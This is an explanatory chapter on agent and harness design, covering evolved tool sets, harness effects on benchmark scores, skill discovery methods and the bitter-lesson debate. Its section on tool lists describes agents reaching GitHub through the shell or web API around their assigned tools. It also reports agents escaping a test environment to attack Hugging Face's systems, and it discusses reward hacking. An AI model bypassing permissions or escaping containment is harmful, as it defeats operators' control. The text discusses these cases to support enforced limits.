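Designing tools by hand takes time, and each new application needs more of them. Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Evolving Agent Interfaces* with a system named Agent S4. One agent attempts computer tasks, and a second agent reads the records of those attempts and writes better tools. For example, if the first agent keeps filling in a spreadsheet cell by cell, the second can write a function that changes many cells at once. The second agent also writes notes on when to use each tool.

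The system keeps a growing collection of tool sets. To make a new one, it draws two existing sets at random, picks the one with the higher test score, and has the second agent revise it. On alternate rounds, it instead picks two sets this way and has the agent combine them. The second agent sees attempts at 30 practice tasks but isn't told which succeeded. The test scores come from 15 other tasks that it never sees, which makes it harder to write tools that work only on the practice tasks. After 30 rounds, the system uses the test scores to choose a final set.

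Agashe and colleagues tested the evolved tools on OSWorld V2, a set of 108 difficult computer tasks. The model Qwen3.8-27B completed 21.3 per cent with the evolved tools, 3.8 times as many as with fixed interfaces. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more expensive model, completed 20.6 per cent in an earlier study, a difference of less than one task. The 108 tasks include the 15 used in choosing the tools, which could slightly favour Agent S4. In a separate run on scientific software, the evolved tools raised the success rate from 41.4 to 58.6 per cent.

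The first agent runs its new tools through a code-execution tool it already had, with the same permissions. In principle, it could have written the same functions during each task, so the new tools resemble options added to a full set of primitive actions. The designer still chooses the practice tasks, the test tasks and the way to score them.

### One model, two scores

A harness can also affect performance through what it lets the model remember. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses features of OpenAI's own system.

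The two harnesses differed mainly in how they managed context. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. If the model works out on move 10 that red tiles reverse the controls but does not write this down, it may have to rediscover the rule when using the standard harness. It is then like an agent in the key-and-door puzzle that cannot tell whether it has the key.

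Retaining this information mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retained reasoning and condensed histories also tripled the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

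OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9 per cent. This fairly describes the model together with that harness, but it is a misleading measure of progress between models if the older model used a different harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

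The standard harness also reflects a designer's choice about memory, so the lower score is not simply a measure of the model's "true" ability either. To learn how well a model will work in a product, an engineer should test it in the harness the product will use. To compare two models, the engineer should run both in the same harness, and preferably repeat the comparison in others.

### When a tool list is not a limit

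Designers often use a tool list to block certain operations. This works like an action mask only if no other tool can produce the same effect. Suppose a company wants an agent to read customer records but never change them, so the designer provides a `read_record` tool and no tool for writing. If the agent also has a shell and can read a file containing the database password, it can write a short script that changes any record. The policy set is then much larger than a designer would expect from the tool list.

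Alier Forment and colleagues observed agents bypassing their assigned tools in a harmless setting. In 21 early runs, they gave agents GitHub's MCP tools but left other ways to access GitHub available. Only six runs used the MCP tools exclusively, and six did the whole task through the shell. Some agents sent requests directly to GitHub's web API. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference. The researchers then removed the credentials that the unwanted methods needed, and all 25 command-line runs with recorded tool calls used only the command line. In the MCP runs, some agents still tried shell commands, but they no longer had a login for GitHub's command-line program.

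An instruction in the prompt changes neither the reward nor the set of policies the agent can carry out. If the prompt forbids changing database records but doing so earns more reward, reinforcement learning will tend to make the agent do it more often. A read-only database account prevents such changes, whatever code the agent writes.

MCP can grant permission for each tool and user, which is an advantage over a shell. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) makes this comparison and describes shell access as all-or-nothing, but an operating system can restrict which files an account may open, and a network can block connections to outside services. Permissions on MCP tools achieve little if the same agent also has an unrestricted shell.

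Mistakes in enforcement can have serious consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Designers should work out an agent's real policy set from its accounts, files and network connections as well as its tool list. They can test a limit by using the agent's permissions to run a harmless script that attempts a forbidden operation, such as changing a dummy customer record. If the script succeeds, the agent could perform that operation too.

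## Letting the agent discover its own skills

A designer who adds multi-step actions by hand has to guess which ones the task needs. An agent could instead discover them, but it would then have to work out where each one may start, what it does and when it ends.

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) warn in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, that finding a problem's structure can take more experience and computation than solving the problem directly. Suppose an agent spends 2 million steps discovering skills, which then cut the training for each new task from 500,000 steps to 100,000. The skills save 400,000 steps per task, so the agent has to learn five tasks to make up for the steps spent on discovery. If it had only one task to learn, it would need fewer steps without the skills.

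### Learning options from the task reward

The most direct approach needs no extra reward. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) trains the options together with the policy that chooses between them. The designer sets only the number of options. Each option has its own policy and a learned probability $\beta$ of stopping in each state.

Suppose the agent arrives in state $s'$ while following option $o$. The value of arriving there is

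$$U(o, s') = (1-\beta)\,Q(s', o) + \beta\,V(s')$$

$Q(s', o)$ is the value of continuing with the option, and $V(s')$ is the expected value of choosing again. The agent uses $U$ to update its value estimates and makes actions that led to high values more likely. It also adjusts $\beta$, raising the probability of ending the option in $s'$ when choosing again is worth more than continuing (for example, 6 rather than 5) and lowering it when continuing is worth more.

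Bacon and colleagues tested this in the four-room grid, with the goal in a doorway. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal to a random square in one of the rooms. Agents with learned options learned the original task about as quickly as agents with only primitive actions, and recovered faster after the goal moved. The learned options tended to end near doorways, where Sutton and colleagues had placed the endings by hand. In three of four Atari games, agents with eight learned options outscored a well-known agent without options.

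But the task reward gives the agent no reason to make its options last. If the agent always picks the option with the highest value when it chooses again, continuing the current option is never worth more than choosing again. Training therefore tends to raise the termination probability $\beta$ and shorten the options. In the Atari experiments in *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017), this probability quickly rose to 100 per cent, so every option lasted a single step.

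Options can also become too general. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes systems that use only one of their skills, or in which every skill is an attempt at the whole task. An agent can earn the full reward in any of these ways without learning anything it can reuse as a building block.

### Charging the agent for changing its mind

Bacon and colleagues made options last longer by adding 0.01 to the estimated advantage of continuing the current option. Harb and colleagues derived this margin from a deliberation cost $\eta$, a penalty applied whenever an option ends. They reasoned that choosing an option takes more computation than following one.

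If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, its average penalty per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.02$, the penalty per step is 0.02 for an option that always ends after one step and about 0.002 for one that continues with probability 0.9.

Harb and colleagues tried two versions of the switching cost $\eta$. One applies the cost only to the rule for ending an option, so the agent still learns its values from the game's own reward, but it may keep following an option when switching would be worth up to $\eta$ more. The other subtracts the cost from the reward, which is an incentive distortion. For example, if $\eta = 0.02$ and we ignore the discount, a policy that earns 10 points with 100 switches scores 8, less than the 8.8 scored by a policy that earns 9 points with 10 switches.

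These are some of the final game scores:

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.02, ending rule only | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03, ending rule only | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| 0.02, subtracted from reward | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| 0.025, subtracted from reward | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

A cost of 0.02 in the ending rule helped in all four games. In Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, the options then ended mainly at intersections. But the scores changed erratically with the size of the cost. Harb and colleagues tested six costs in Asterix, from 0.005 to 0.03 in steps of 0.005, each subtracted from the reward. The scores, in order, were 3,200, 700, 3,500, 6,800, 8,700 and 2,450. Some of this variation is probably chance. The right cost also depends on how large the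 game's rewards are, so a designer who no longer writes options still has to tune the cost.

### Options from the layout of the states

Other methods ignore the task reward and look at which states are next to each other. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling introduced one such method in 2017, and its options are known as eigenoptions. Suppose each state $s$ has a number $e(s)$. An operation called the graph Laplacian replaces that number with the sum of its differences from the neighbouring states' numbers:

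$$(Le)(s) = \sum_{s' \text{ next to } s} \big[e(s) - e(s')\big]$$

An eigenvector is a set of numbers that this operation only multiplies by a constant. If the constant is small, the numbers change slowly from one state to the next. In a corridor of five squares, the slowest-changing eigenvector, apart from the one with the same number everywhere, is

$$0.95,\quad 0.59,\quad 0,\quad -0.59,\quad -0.95$$

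The agent trains an option with the pseudo-reward $e(s') - e(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. With these numbers, the option learns to walk to the left end of the corridor, and it ends there because no further move earns anything. Reversing the signs gives an option that walks to the right end. The next eigenvector is 0.81, −0.31, −1, −0.31, 0.81, and reversing its signs gives an option that walks to the middle. Any round trip earns nothing, apart from the effect of discounting, for the same reason as in potential-based shaping.

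If two rooms share a doorway, the slowest-changing eigenvector is positive in one room and negative in the other. The resulting option takes the agent through the doorway to the far side of the next room, whereas a hand-written hallway option would stop at the doorway. Going past the doorway helps if the goal is deep inside the next room, but not if the goal is in the doorway itself.

Calculating the Laplacian directly requires a map of every state. An agent can get similar information from experience by learning the successor representation, which records how often it expects to visit each state $s'$ after starting from $s$:

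$$\Psi(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(S_t = s') \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the agent is in $s'$ and 0 otherwise. The agent can therefore learn $\Psi$ like an ordinary value function, as if each visit to $s'$ earned a reward of 1. If the agent moves along the corridor at random and stays put whenever it hits an end, $\Psi$ has the same eigenvectors as the Laplacian. If it explores differently, the eigenvectors may differ, so the designer's choice of exploration method affects which options the agent discovers.

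### Skills that another network can tell apart

Eysenbach and colleagues take a different approach in their method, DIAYN, short for the paper's title. It trains a set of skills that lead to different states, without any task reward:

1. At the start of each episode, the program picks a skill $z$ at random, with equal probability for each.
2. The policy receives $z$ along with the state and follows that skill for the whole episode.
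3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and estimates which skill the agent is using.
4. The agent earns a pseudo-reward when the discriminator gives a high probability to the correct skill, and the discriminator learns from the states the agent visited.

The objective is

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{H}[Z] - \mathcal{H}[Z \mid S] + \mathcal{H}[A \mid S, Z]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the program uses all the skills equally often. The second term, which has a minus sign, makes it easy to identify the skill from the state. The third makes the agent act as randomly as it can within each skill. A skill that acts randomly but must remain recognisable has to stay well away from the states the other skills visit.

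The pseudo-reward for visiting state $s$ is

$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Here $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and $p(z)$ is the probability that the program picks that skill. With four equally likely skills, the agent's reward is $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.25 \approx 1.28$ per step when the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9. The reward is 0 when that probability is 0.25, the same as guessing at random, and about $-0.92$ when it is 0.1.

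In a simple grid, the best pair of skills divides the squares evenly, and each skill wanders over its own half. The randomness term favours a short border between the halves, because the agent has to avoid some moves near the border. The skills therefore tend to divide a building at a doorway, even though the agent is given no information about doorways.

Keeping the probability of picking each skill fixed was important. An earlier method also learned these probabilities, and it picked the most distinctive skills more and more often, so the others got little training. When Eysenbach and colleagues let their system learn the probabilities, the effective number of skills fell about tenfold.

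"Diversity Is All You Need" tested its method, DIAYN, on three standard simulated robots, then scored the skills with the usual task rewards, which the agents had never received. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, while standard algorithms trained on the task reward reach between 1,000 and 3,000. But a hopper can score 1,000 by standing still for the whole episode, so these scores are weak evidence that it learned to hop well. The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. The four-legged ant mostly moved in curves, and none of its skills scored above 1,000, which is roughly the score for doing nothing.

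The ant's skills were more useful in combination. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy to choose a new skill every 100 steps, rewarding it only for reaching five waypoints in order. It did better than standard algorithms without skills, which performed poorly. In another test, an agent that started from the best DIAYN skill learned the usual running and hopping tasks faster. That comparison did not count the steps spent discovering the skills, so it shows faster learning overall only if those steps can be ignored or the agent reuses the skills on many tasks.

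### Rewarding distance as well as difference

DIAYN gives the agent little extra reward for travelling far. Once the discriminator assigns 90 per cent probability to the correct skill, raising that to 99 per cent adds less than 0.1 to the pseudo-reward. Four skills that each keep the agent still in a slightly different pose can earn nearly the maximum. The randomness term pushes the skills apart, but possibly not by much.

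Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, reward distance instead. They measure it by the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. A network $\phi$ places each state on a map with only a few dimensions, and a constraint prevents neighbouring states from being more than 1 unit apart on the map. Each skill $z$ is a direction on the map, with the pseudo-reward

$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^\top z$$

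Suppose a skill points along the map's first axis, and one step takes the agent from (3, 2) to (3.8, 2.5). The agent earns a reward of 0.8 for that step and would lose 0.8 by stepping back. A hundred such steps forward earn 80, but standing still earns nothing, even in a distinctive pose.

Measuring distance in steps also makes sense when the agent sees only camera images. Two images may differ in thousands of pixels because a shadow moved, or look nearly identical although the robot has walked a long way. An earlier method that measured distance directly between observations worked when it was given the robot's position and joint angles, but it failed to discover walking from images.

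Park and colleagues compared METRA with eleven earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA discovered varied ways for a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move, using images of 64 by 64 pixels. Methods that only sought out new states often got stuck trying new combinations of joint angles. Park and colleagues then froze the skills and trained a second policy to choose between them. METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on all five tasks. The agent could also reach a chosen goal without more training, by picking the skill that pointed towards the goal on the map.

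For the walking robots, the comparison measured how much ground the skills covered, which is close to what METRA rewards. Learning to balance on one leg would not raise the score.

The map also assigns the same distance in both directions. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 50 steps to climb back, the constraint allows only 1 unit between the two places. METRA may therefore barely distinguish the top from the bottom. Park and colleagues suggest replacing the measure with one that allows different distances each way.

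### How many good policies the skills can include

Even with perfect training, a method like DIAYN would not learn every useful skill. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves this for methods that maximise the mutual information between skills and states, which makes up the first two terms of DIAYN's objective.

A policy can be described by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The descriptions of all possible policies form a shape with flat sides and corners. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's return is the average of the rewards weighted by these shares, so at least one best policy is always at a corner. The mutual-information objective also puts every skill at a corner, because it favours skills as far as possible from their average. Each skill is therefore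 the best policy for some reward.

But the skills cover only some of the corners. Under a mild technical condition, the number of distinct skills cannot exceed the number of states. A problem with ten states and four actions can have as many as $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, corners, but this method finds at most ten distinct skills, so a designer who asks for 1,000 will get duplicates. In one example with three states, the method found only two distinct skills.

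An agent that must follow one of these skills throughout may therefore have a large restriction loss. Switching between skills can produce more policies, but not necessarily the best one.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the skills' average state distribution is the best starting point, in the worst case, for adapting to an unknown reward. They score a starting point by the return the agent still misses after adapting, plus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. However, the proof assumes that the agent can directly adjust how often it visits each state, while a real agent can only change its policy and then has to find out which states the new policy visits. These results support using discovered skills as a starting point for further training more than as a finished library.

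### What the designer still has to decide

Discovery methods do not require a list of skills, but designers still influence what the agent finds, most clearly through their choice of input for the discriminator. The ant's state has 111 numbers, so its skills could differ in ways unrelated to where it goes. For the waypoint task, Eysenbach and colleagues also tried giving the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass. The skills then had to lead to different places, and the ant did better. Restricting the input this way is a hint that position matters, just as a reward for moving would be. It would be a bad hint if the task were to wave a leg, because the discriminator's input would not include the leg.

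Park and colleagues did not restrict the state in this way, but they coloured the floor so that the images would show where the walking robots were. On a plain floor, two distant places might look the same to the camera.

The designer also has to choose how many skills the agent learns. Bacon and colleagues' method needs this number as an input. Park and colleagues used different kinds of skills for different robots: two-dimensional directions for the ant and humanoid, four-dimensional directions for the four-legged robot seen through a camera, 16 separate skills for the half-cheetah, and 24 for a robot arm in a kitchen. If the agent can learn only a few skills, it has to leave something out, and the distance measure helps determine what. In a large key-and-door puzzle, picking up the key takes one step, while crossing a room takes many, so a small METRA map might represent the rooms well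 and leave out the key.

Klissarov and colleagues describe several assumptions that make discovery manageable, such as giving each option one objective, letting it start anywhere, or ending it after a fixed time. With these assumptions, the agent doesn't have to search every possible set of options, but they can exclude useful options. For example, an option limited to 10 steps cannot cross a room 15 steps wide.

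A designer can also ask a language model to propose the skills. Klissarov and colleagues include such models among the sources of prior knowledge that can make discovery easier. For a kitchen robot, the model might suggest "open the drawer" and write a pseudo-reward for pulling the handle. If the drawer opens with a push, the robot will learn the wrong skill. The model's suggestions draw on its training text, so the designer may not know which assumptions they contain.

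It is less clear whether discovered skills are as good as hand-made ones. Bacon, Eysenbach, Park and their colleagues compared their systems with agents that had no skills or with other discovery methods, not with skills an engineer had written for the same task. A fair comparison would count both the experience the agent needs to discover skills and the time an engineer needs to write them. Hand-made skills have a clear advantage when a designer already knows a good set, since the agent can use them from the first step. Discovery makes more sense when the agent will face many tasks and nobody knows which skills those tasks will require.

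Discovered skills, like hand-made ones, are safer if the agent keeps its primitive actions. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

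## Deciding when to remove hand-built structure

Agents that discover their own skills still depend on many choices their designers made. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, thinks designers should make as few such choices as possible. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems.

### Sutton's argument

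Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research. His argument has three premises:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so researchers have far more of it within slightly longer than a typical project.
2. Search and learning keep improving as they get more computation.
3. Built-in human knowledge helps at first, but the benefit levels off, and the knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

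Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" concludes that systems based on search and learning eventually outperform systems built on human knowledge. It therefore recommends that designers build in ways of making discoveries and leave out what people have already discovered.

His evidence is historical. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers in computer chess had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

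The third premise is the weakest. Sutton accepts that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says they usually do in practice, because time spent on one is taken from the other and researchers become attached to their approach. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad but "has always turned out to be bad". He also called the lesson an observation about one period of history, which need not hold for the next 70 years. It is therefore better advice for someone planning a decade of research than for an engineer who needs a working robot within months.

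Sutton's 2026 statements leave some room for built-in knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that prior knowledge and learning should be friends, although "in practice they have been enemies". According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he expects future textbooks to recommend some good domain knowledge, while agents develop most of their concepts themselves. He also does not think more computation is enough. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of new ideas.

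### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that human design has moved to other parts of the system, such as the network's architecture, the labels on its training data and the way engineers train it.

His main example is the convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image. The designer has built in the knowledge that a cat looks the same in any corner of a picture. This greatly reduces the number of weights to learn. A layer that turns a 100-by-100 greyscale image into another of the same size has 100 million weights if it uses a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels, but only nine if it applies one three-by-three filter everywhere.

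Sutton's essay also mentions convolution among the few things that modern vision networks still build in. Sutton and Brooks agree that engineers build it in but disagree about how much it matters. A reader commenting on Brooks's post suggests a useful test, which is that good structure rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones, so its restriction loss is zero.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks concedes that speech recognition and image labelling improved so much partly because engineers dropped hand-made models of speech sounds and edges. But speech systems still do not learn from the raw microphone signal. Engineers typically cut the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering that preserve what a human listener needs.

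Designers also do much of their work when they set up the problem. Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, asks how many engineers it took to build the simulators that train self-driving cars. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, says training agents to use computers requires building copies of applications such as Slack and Gmail, which takes a lot of labour. Brooks would count this work as built-in knowledge. Javed sees it as a bottleneck and wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience.

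Sutton calls language models an example of his lesson because they use enormous computation, and a counterexample because they depend on human text. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, but that is still a prediction.

Brooks shows that successful systems have always contained human design. An engineer cannot tell from this which parts to keep, because humans designed both the convolution he defends and the edge detectors that were later dropped. His recommendation to count all the resources a solution uses, including human work and energy, is more useful for that decision.

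### Three different objections to structure

Someone who cites the bitter lesson against a piece of structure may be making any of three claims:

| Claim | When it is true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure lowers the final ceiling | It removes the best policies | Train with and without it until neither score rises |
| Structure stops paying once data are plentiful | The learner can find out for itself what the designer supplied | Compare the two at increasing amounts of data |
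| Structure costs more to maintain than it returns | Its upkeep is worth more than the improvement | Record the hours spent and the value of the extra successes |

Hand-built structure can stop helping even when it doesn't limit what an agent can learn. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* (2018) argues that designers can give an agent knowledge without imposing such a limit. Potential-based shaping is a clear example because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The guide policies that took the first steps of each attempt also left the learner free to find any policy, but their advantage largely disappeared once demonstrations were plentiful.

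Structure can also cost more than it is worth while it still improves performance. Suppose a set of special tools raises an agent's success rate from 65 to 67 per cent on 10,000 tasks a month. That is 200 more successes, worth $1,000 at $5 each. If an engineer spends two days a month repairing the tools, at $800 a day, the company loses $600 a month by keeping them.

### The budget at which the choice changes

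Suppose an agent with hand-built structure learns quickly but can never succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. An agent without it learns more slowly and has a ceiling of 95 per cent. After $n$ million training steps, their success rates in per cent are

$$S(n) = 80\,(1 - e^{-n}), \qquad U(n) = 95\,(1 - e^{-n/5})$$

| Training steps (millions) | With structure | Without structure |
|---|---|---|
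| 1 | 51% | 17% |
| 3 | 76% | 43% |
| 9.2 | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 80% | 93% |

By the time the curves cross, the structured agent has almost reached its ceiling. We can therefore find the crossing by asking when the other agent reaches 80 per cent:

$$n = 5 \ln\frac{95}{95-80} \approx 9.2$$

With a budget below 9.2 million steps, the structure is worth having. With a larger budget, the designer should leave it out.

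If the structured agent instead had a ceiling of 95 per cent and still learned five times as fast, the curves would never cross. Its lead would shrink from 15 points at 9.2 million steps to less than 2 points at 20 million. By then the structure would barely help, even though it had never lowered the ceiling.

Sutton's first premise is about how quickly computing budgets grow. If a laboratory can run 2 million simulated steps today and that number doubles every year, it will pass the crossing at 9.2 million steps in about 2.2 years. In 2019, Brooks cited reports that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. With a doubling time of twenty years, the laboratory would need 44 years unless it bought more chips. Cheaper computation also helps less when the experience has to come from a real robot. At 20 decisions a second, a robot needs 128 hours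 to take 9.2 million steps, however fast its computer is.

The designer could also use the structure first and remove it later. Suppose that after removal the agent keeps its current success rate and then improves as fast as an unstructured agent with the same success rate. At a success rate of $p$, the structured agent gains $80-p$ points per million steps, and the unstructured one gains $(95-p)/5$. The two speeds are equal at $p = 76.25$, which the structured agent reaches after about 3.1 million steps. If the designer removes the structure at that point, the agent reaches 90 per cent after about 9.7 million steps in total, compared with 14.7 million for an agent that never had the structure.

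This calculation assumes that removing the structure does no immediate damage. That assumption can be badly wrong, as it was for the agents that collapsed when they lost their action masks.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI Five, a team of learned agents, beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. OpenAI's engineers had written scripts that chose which items each character bought and the order in which it gained abilities, although The Gradient's 2018 essay describes OpenAI's Dota agents as needing no human knowledge. The match was also limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

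OpenAI's paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that the agents might eventually have played better without the scripts, but reached superhuman level while the scripts were still in place. The scripts may therefore have limited how well the agents could eventually play, but the agents won before reaching that limit. The small pool of characters also made the task smaller, so the victory is weak evidence of how well the agents would have played the full game.

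AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, started by imitating recordings of human games. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept its policy close to the imitation policy. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players, whereas the policy trained only on recordings ranked above about 84 per cent. Learning from human examples therefore did not limit AlphaStar to the level of the typical player in the recordings. DeepMind found that agents trained without human data were much weaker.

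That result counts against removing human knowledge early, at least with the amount of computation DeepMind used. It does not show that StarCraft will always need demonstrations. In chess and Go, programs trained only on wins and losses overtook programs that had started from human games.

AlphaStar also had a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind wanted it to win through strategy rather than speed no human could match. Lifting the limit might have produced more wins, but those wins would not have shown that it could win through strategy. The limit was part of the goal, so better learning was no reason to remove it.

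### Robots that no longer use movement primitives

Vision-language-action models can produce a much wider range of movements than the formulas that many earlier robots used, but most still rely on a fixed position controller. This controller is easy to maintain and suits tasks such as folding a towel, but it could limit performance in tasks that depend on force. Brooks also thinks the training data leave out too much. Some companies train humanoid robots on videos of people at work, which show how hands move but not what they feel. He describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long with her fingertips numbed.

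Larger models trained on the same videos would still have no touch data. Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he is not a neutral judge, but the match experiment supports his point about touch.

Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) credits deep learning with radically improving how quickly and skilfully robots perceive and interact with their surroundings. But when the reporter asked people who build two leading humanoids whether their robots could handle any stairs or doorway, one replied "Not reliably". We can't tell from that answer whether the controllers, the sensors or the training data are to blame.

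### Elaborate and minimal coding agents

Coding agents are a clearer test, because engineers can run the same model with different amounts of structure. In the original SWE-agent experiments of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18 per cent of 300 software bugs when given specially designed commands and 11 per cent when given an ordinary shell.

The same research group later released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of code and whose only tool is the shell. In 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed about 65 per cent of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while the full SWE-agent fixed about 67 per cent. The difference is about eight bugs, which could be chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, the minimal agent fixed about 74 per cent, while the same model fixed 81 per cent in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's set-up differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the value of extra tools.

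The special commands seem to have become less valuable as models improved, but several problems weaken this evidence. The two comparisons used different sets of bugs. The bugs and their repairs are also public, and OpenAI reported in 2026 that leading models had seen some of them in training. A model that has memorized a repair does not need a good search tool, so memorization can make the harness look less useful than it is. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct repairs, which lowers the scores of agents that find those repairs and can hide real differences between harnesses.

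Structure can also help without raising the average score much. The simple editing tools made a weak model more reliable but barely changed its average. Even a strong model like GPT-6 Astra benefited from a harness that preserved its reasoning. An engineer might therefore drop the special editing commands for a strong model but keep the parts that manage its memory.

Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the model. They say the harness remains, but the share of the agent's behaviour it has to supply changes. With each new model, engineers can remove one part of the harness at a time, rerun a set of private tasks, and check reliability and cost as well as average success.

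### Phasing structure out

When structure takes the form of a penalty, the designer can reduce its weight during training, but performance may not change smoothly. Suppose a robot loses 1 point whenever it leaves the demonstrated path, but a shortcut would earn it an extra 0.3. The best policy stays the same until the penalty falls below 0.3, when the shortcut becomes the better choice. A steady score early on therefore does not show that the penalty is harmless. The designer should reduce the penalty to zero and then continue training, because the agent's value estimates still reflect the old penalties.

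The designer can widen a bound, such as the limit on a learned correction, in stages. To decide when to widen it, the designer can train a copy of the agent with a wider bound and compare the two agents. If the copy does no better after a reasonable amount of training, the old bound may not be limiting the agent's performance.

Restoring primitive actions takes more care, because the agent may rarely try them. Suppose a policy chooses among four options with logits of 5, 0, 0 and 0. If the designer adds a primitive action with a logit of 0, the agent picks it about 0.7 per cent of the time. Starting its logit at 2.1 raises this to about 5 per cent, which is enough for the agent to learn whether the action is useful. The designer can leave the old options in place at first and delete one only after checking that the agent succeeds as often without it, including in rare situations such as a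 stuck door.

After each change, the designer should test the agent without the structure and keep the previous version in case performance falls. A temporary fall may only mean that the agent needs more practice. If performance does not recover within the available training budget, the structure is still worth keeping.

Some limits, such as a read-only database account or a safety shield, should stay even if the agent would score higher without them, because they protect things the reward leaves out. More training makes the agent better at earning its reward, but that is not a reason to remove these limits.

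## Testing whether the assumptions have only moved

A limit can also make up for a fault in the reward that the designer never noticed. A robot that always behaves as intended may have a good reward, or it may lack the actions needed to exploit a bad one. Nobody can tell which by watching the robot, so an audit of a finished design has to change the design and retrain the agent.

### Listing the assumptions

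Suppose a designer wants a robot to move parts from a tray into a box, but the reward counts the parts that a camera detects leaving the tray. An auditor first lists each assumption, the component it is built into, and a way to relax or check it.

| Assumption | Where it is built in | How to relax or check it |
|---|---|---|
| A gentle grip is enough | Limit on finger force | Double the limit |
| The planned path is nearly right | 3 mm bound on the learned correction | Widen it to 6 mm, then 12 mm |
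| Parts never need pushing | No pushing action | Add one |
| People grasp parts well | Penalty for departing from demonstrations | Halve the weight, then remove it |
| A grasp has worked once the fingers stop moving | Pseudo-reward for the grasping skill | Train the skill on the task's own reward |
| A part that has left the tray is in the box | Task reward | Count the parts in the box |

### Trying known solutions before training

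The auditor next takes a solution known to work and runs it through the design's actions, controller and limits. If the design cannot reproduce it, more training will not help. If it can, the restriction loss is at most the gap between that solution's return and the best possible one.

Another useful test is to write a policy that cheats. Before training any agents, Osei wrote two policies for the cleaning robot, one that covered dirt and one that delivered it to the bin, and ran both on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt had an average final sensor score of 24.0 and delivered no loads. The honest policy scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 loads on average. The reward therefore gave the robot no reason to prefer honest cleaning.

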